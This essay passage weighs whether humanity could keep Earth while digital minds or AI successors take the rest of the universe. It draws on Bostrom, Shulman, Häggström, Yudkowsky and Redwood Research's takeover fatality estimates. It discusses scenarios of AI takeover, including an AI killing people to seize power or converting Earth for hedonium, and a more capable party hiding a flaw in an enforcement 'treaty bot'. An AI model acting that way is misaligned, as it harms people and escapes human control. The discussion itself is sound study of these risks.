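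Humanists also need to say who belongs to "us". Many of them would welcome gradual change in which each generation descends from the last and approves of the next, even if our distant descendants ended up as different from us as we are from our ape ancestors. So their preference can't be for a fixed set of genes. Shiller's succession is also gradual, and parents would choose and love their artificial children. A humanist who accepts gradual biological change but rejects Shiller's succession has to explain why being born to human parents matters more than being raised by them, a claim that adoptive families will find hard to accept.

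## Could humanity keep Earth and leave the rest of space to others?

People can go on living on Earth with one planet and the sunlight that falls on it. Someone who wants as much good experience as possible wants all the matter within reach, but almost all of that is elsewhere. That person could perhaps agree with someone who wants humanity to keep Earth about how resources should be divided, even if they disagree completely about what is valuable.

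### The price of one planet

A civilisation that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up slightly less than half a billionth of its energy by letting through the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If there are 10²² stars within reach, that sunlight is about one part in 2 × 10³¹ of the light from all of them.

The same loss looks enormous when counted in lives. If a star could run 10²⁵ digital minds, as Bostrom estimates, the sunlight that reaches Earth could run 4.5 quadrillion of them, or about 550,000 for each person now alive.

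If builders spared Earth, they would probably lose more from the delay than from the sunlight they left for it. Builders in a hurry would have to work around a living planet instead of taking it apart or boiling its oceans with waste heat. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people alive would slow an industrial expansion by probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year. In total, the builders would lose less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually use.

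A strict maximiser, who always prefers the larger total, would still have to object to humanity keeping Earth. Even a billionth of an astronomical number of lives is a great many, and on the total view nothing that happens elsewhere makes up for losing them. Such a person might leave us alone out of caution while we could still fight back, but not once we were helpless.

People who give some weight to other views need not object. Suppose we score each future from 0 to 1 on the total view and again on a human-centred view. Sparing the Earth lowers the first score by less than a billionth, while destroying it could lower the second from nearly 1 to 0. If *w* is the weight we give the human-centred view, then:

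> spare the Earth if w × 1 > (1 − w) × 0.000000001

Giving the human-centred view a weight of a billionth is enough to justify keeping Earth for humanity, but this result depends on the scoring. If we added up lives instead, each person would have to count for more than 550,000 digital minds on the human-centred view, and far more if we gave that view little weight. Shulman and Bostrom accept that, on some ways of handling moral uncertainty, we should spend everything on super-beneficiaries even if we doubt that this is the best use of resources. They find it more plausible that we should set something aside for existing humans. That seems right, because if we always follow the view with the largest numbers, the other views have no weight in practice.

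### A galaxy for humanity

Bostrom made a far more generous proposal in *Superintelligence* (2014). He was considering an AI that would work out what is morally right and do it. If hedonistic utilitarianism were true, the AI might convert the accessible universe into hedonium. We would probably all die, because human brains are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure.

Bostrom suggested setting aside the Milky Way for humans and other animals, who could thrive there for billions of years, and letting the AI convert the other hundred billion galaxies. The result would be nearly as good "in fractional terms". He was inclined to prefer this, and thought the preference consistent with "placing great weight on morality".

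In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) doubts that keeping the Milky Way for humanity would be a small sacrifice. He imagines Bostrom making the decision as he finishes programming the AI. The other galaxies are the same either way, so only the Milky Way matters to the choice. Bostrom might be choosing 10²⁴ thriving beings there over 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, Häggström argues, this would be far worse than any other immoral act ever committed on Earth. He compares defending the choice because the fraction lost is small to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive.

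On the total view, Häggström is right about the act of keeping the preserve, because it loses the same amount of value whether the other galaxies contain hedonium or nothing. But a billionaire who gives away everything except a comfortable house still places great weight on morality, even though selling the house would save more lives. Bostrom's claim is therefore more plausible as a description of someone's priorities than as a defence of keeping the preserve. Häggström shares the preference for the preserve and admits that he doesn't know what he would do.

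His objection also assumes that we know hedonistic utilitarianism is true. If we are unsure, keeping one galaxy is a hedge against being wrong. But Häggström also imagines a case in which this hedge could fail, where an AI discovers that every sentient creature suffers more than it enjoys and that evolution has deluded us about our own happiness. A hedonistic utilitarian would then want no sentient life anywhere, including in the preserve.

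An AI that acted on the true morality might not let us keep Earth. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) responds to the hope that a superintelligent machine would reason too well about ethics to wipe us out. He points out that this hope requires three disputed claims: that there is an objectively true morality, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and that discovering it would make the agent obey it. He is sceptical that all three are true. If they are, and the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the machine would kill us because morality required it. If any of them is false, we might be able to choose the machine's values, and would have to decide between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe.

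### Dividing resources with digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom discuss a similar compromise without assuming that any one moral theory is true. They compare three policies:

- **A:** Humans get all the resources.
- **B:** Super-beneficiaries get all the resources.
- **C:** Super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent.

For a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99 per cent as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom think C may also be more than 90 per cent as desirable as A from an ordinary human point of view, because digital minds would make the world much richer. Even within our solar system, 0.01 per cent of the Sun's output is about 220,000 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Shared equally, it would give each person now alive nearly five trillion watts, roughly a quarter of the power all of humanity uses today.

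The 90 per cent figure assumes that limited resources can satisfy most of what people want. Someone with a house, good health, a family and several thousand years to live might care little about owning a second star. But under some human-centred values, more resources always add value. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a "humanity forever" view, on which a future run by AI successors might seem empty of what we care about today, even if nobody in it did anything morally offensive. For someone who holds this view and also thinks that twice as many human civilisations are twice as good, C is only 0.01 per cent as good as A. The compromise works best when at least one side is easy to satisfy, as it would be if value had an upper limit.

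Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest minimum shares. They think the strongest case is for giving everyone a fantastically good life. They see a weaker case for giving each person a quadrillionth of the accessible universe, which would be ten million stars if there are 10²². They think the case for letting present humanity control something like 10 per cent is weaker still. Total utilitarians don't mind where or when good things happen, so their share could be in faraway galaxies in the distant future.

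The table compares these proposals, taking the universe to be a hundred billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each.

| What humanity keeps | Share of the total | Digital minds that could have run on it at any one time |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth's sunlight | 1 in 2 × 10³¹ | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| The Sun's whole output | 1 in 10²² | 10²⁵ |
| The Milky Way | 1 in 10¹¹ | 10³⁶ |
| 0.01 per cent of everything | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁴³ |
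| 10 per cent of everything | 1 in 10 | 10⁴⁶ |

Shulman and Bostrom think keeping such a bargain would be harder than designing it. If a government paid an equal basic income to everyone, including digital minds, the digital population could grow so fast that each payment would fall below what a human needs to stay alive. If officials instead spent the money where it did the most good, they might fund a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. Digital minds could also outvote humans and change the rules on taxes and property.

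We could limit how fast digital minds reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom point out that we would probably accept such limits on ourselves if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, so the limits may be less unjust than they sound. We could also design most digital minds to want to protect humanity's share. Shulman and Bostrom defend that share by noting that societies already support minorities with expensive needs, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. But they recognise that it may be wrong to engineer minds to agree to an arrangement. We would be uneasy about parents who edited their children's genes to make them obedient, even if the children later said they were glad.

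### Would a powerful agent honour it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a superintelligent AI would not have enough reason to spare us just because doing so would take few of its resources. He compares Earth's share of the Sun's light to about $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily send a stranger $77, but he won't unless he wants to.

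Trading with the AI might not be enough to keep our sunlight. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but Yudkowsky points out that the proof assumes both countries go on existing. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work wasn't always worth the cost of their hay, and some were killed for glue. A selfish AI would likewise compare what we could make using our sunlight to what it could make using the same light.

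Yudkowsky's example is a good reply to people who think the size of the solar system will keep us safe, but it concerns an agent that doesn't care about us. A hedonistic AI would care, and would count each person's happiness in full. It would still convert the planet, because the same sunlight could support more happy minds.

Redwood Research's analysis accepts that an AI with no reason to keep us alive would let us die, but argues that even a very slight reason could be enough, because sparing us would mean giving up so little. The AI might come to care somewhat about people during training, or expect to meet aliens who would reward it for sparing us. The analysis gives a guess of about 85 per cent for the chance that the AI would have some such motive, and about 70 per cent for the chance that it would have one strong enough to stop industrial expansion from killing us. One commenter guessed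 that the chance of an AI caring even a little was no more than 10 to 15 per cent.

The reply also has exceptions. An impatient AI might not accept a month's delay, and AIs racing one another might be unable to wait. An AI might also kill people to seize power, while they could still resist. Altogether, Redwood Research estimates that if AIs took over against their developers' intentions, about half of all people would die in expectation, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. An AI that wanted us alive could still destroy the biosphere and keep us in a shelter. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has compared the niceness we might expect from AI to humans being somewhat nice to animals, according to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* People protect some animals but also run factory farms.

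Whether an AI that cares a little about humanity would spare the Earth depends on how it cares. Suppose one woman gives a thousandth of her income to protect a marsh, so she gives more as she gets richer. Another thinks the marsh is worth $5,000 and will sell it to the first builder who offers $6,000, however rich she is. An AI like the first woman would spare the Earth, because the Earth is such a small fraction of what it has. An AI like the second would give up the Earth as soon as it found a better use for the sunlight, and running 4.5 quadrillion digital minds might well be a better use. Bostrom and Häggström disagree about the same thing when they argue over whether fractions matter.

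### Living on Earth without deciding anything

People could also survive on Earth but lose control of their future. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes meeting a developer at a large AI company who expects an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. The developer would have preferred a different outcome but considered this one much better than everyone dying. After three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo found that many people there regard such a "handover" as one of the better outcomes.

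Teslo reads the essayist Scott Alexander as one of them. If we built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it shared our values, Alexander would rather let it choose its own direction and ours, and he suggests asking it to "arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo asks how we could establish that the AI was benevolent, what democracy would mean afterwards, and when most of humanity would have consented. Humans would become "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer directed.

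An adult whose guardian makes every important decision has lost something, even if the guardian always chooses well. Someone who values self-government therefore has a reason to reject a preserve that keeps people safe and rich but leaves them no say in how they live, though a hedonist might see nothing wrong with it if the inhabitants were happy. The same objection applies to the token population of humans that Shiller would allow, if other beings decided how many villages to keep.

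Humanity could leave distant galaxies and other star systems to whoever lived there and still govern itself on Earth, just as the citizens of a small country govern themselves without governing its neighbours. Teslo's objection is much weaker against that arrangement, provided that it lasts.

This division might not last, because whoever controls most of the resources will also have most of the power. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a society with access to space could quickly dwarf societies without it and leave them powerless in a conflict. A utilitarian may see leaving people 0.01 per cent of the resources as a trivial concession, but those people can't defend their share against whoever has the rest. They would depend on their neighbours' goodwill or on a treaty that nobody could break.

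Bostrom and Shulman suggest that "treaty bots", AIs built to enforce an agreement permanently, could make such a treaty possible. The two sides might design the bot together, but the more capable side could hide a flaw that the other would never find. Or the less capable side could design the bot and the more capable side could inspect it. That would be safer for humans dealing with a superintelligence, if humans were able to build a good enough bot. They would have to do this while they still had enough power to insist on it.

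### Who may give the galaxies away?

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes how people with different values could make moral trades, in which each side gives up something it cares about less for something it cares about more. If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob about litter, Bob can agree to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world has improved. Similarly, people with common-sense values could take the Milky Way and total utilitarians could take the other galaxies. Each group would get almost everything it wanted, possibly even if one was much smaller than the other. But even if everyone would keep such a treaty, someone would need the right to make it.

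Moral trade works here because the two groups want different things. If both wanted every galaxy, one for pleasure and the other for knowledge, they might have little to trade. Similarly, people who worship different gods may gain less from a deal with each other than from one with an environmentalist, since nobody can dedicate a temple exclusively to both gods. So moral trade is better at protecting humanity from total utilitarians than at settling disputes between rival maximisers.

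Trade also gives people a reason to make threats, such as threatening to fill galaxies with dolorium unless a rival gives them what they want. Forethought warns that if people carried out even a small fraction of such threats, the harm could cancel most of the future's value on many moral views. Under majority rule, a majority could ban something that it mildly dislikes but that a minority values enormously. If only a few people hold power, most values may have no one to bargain for them.

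All these bargains assume that the parties already own what they trade, but nobody owns other galaxies. Bostrom and Shulman think governments should reduce the risk of conflict over resources in space by supplementing the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bars countries from claiming territory there. Caviola and Saad wrote in *Futures with Digital Minds* that in 2025 they knew of no government with a plan even for the arrival of digital minds.

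Most people might not want to give the galaxies away. A commenter on *On Eating the Sun* was baffled by how casually some people discuss dismantling the Sun, and predicted that under even a vaguely democratic system, many people would want to go on living on Earth in their physical bodies. That prediction doesn't cover what they would want done with stars they will never visit. Some might give those up, while others might want them for their descendants, or think it wrong to turn a galaxy into hedonium no matter who owns it. Moral trade has little to offer people with this last objection, because better terms wouldn't address it.

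A company or billionaire who promised humanity the Earth in return for everything else would be bargaining with things they never owned. Even a vote of everyone now alive would leave out later generations and any aliens living in other galaxies. But waiting for a perfectly fair decision is risky too, because humans may never again have as much bargaining power as they do now. Forethought adds that people who are already very rich may be harder to satisfy, because they may still want more galaxies.

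Governments could agree now that nobody may destroy the Earth or take control of it from the people who live here, and leave the other galaxies unassigned until many more people have had a say.
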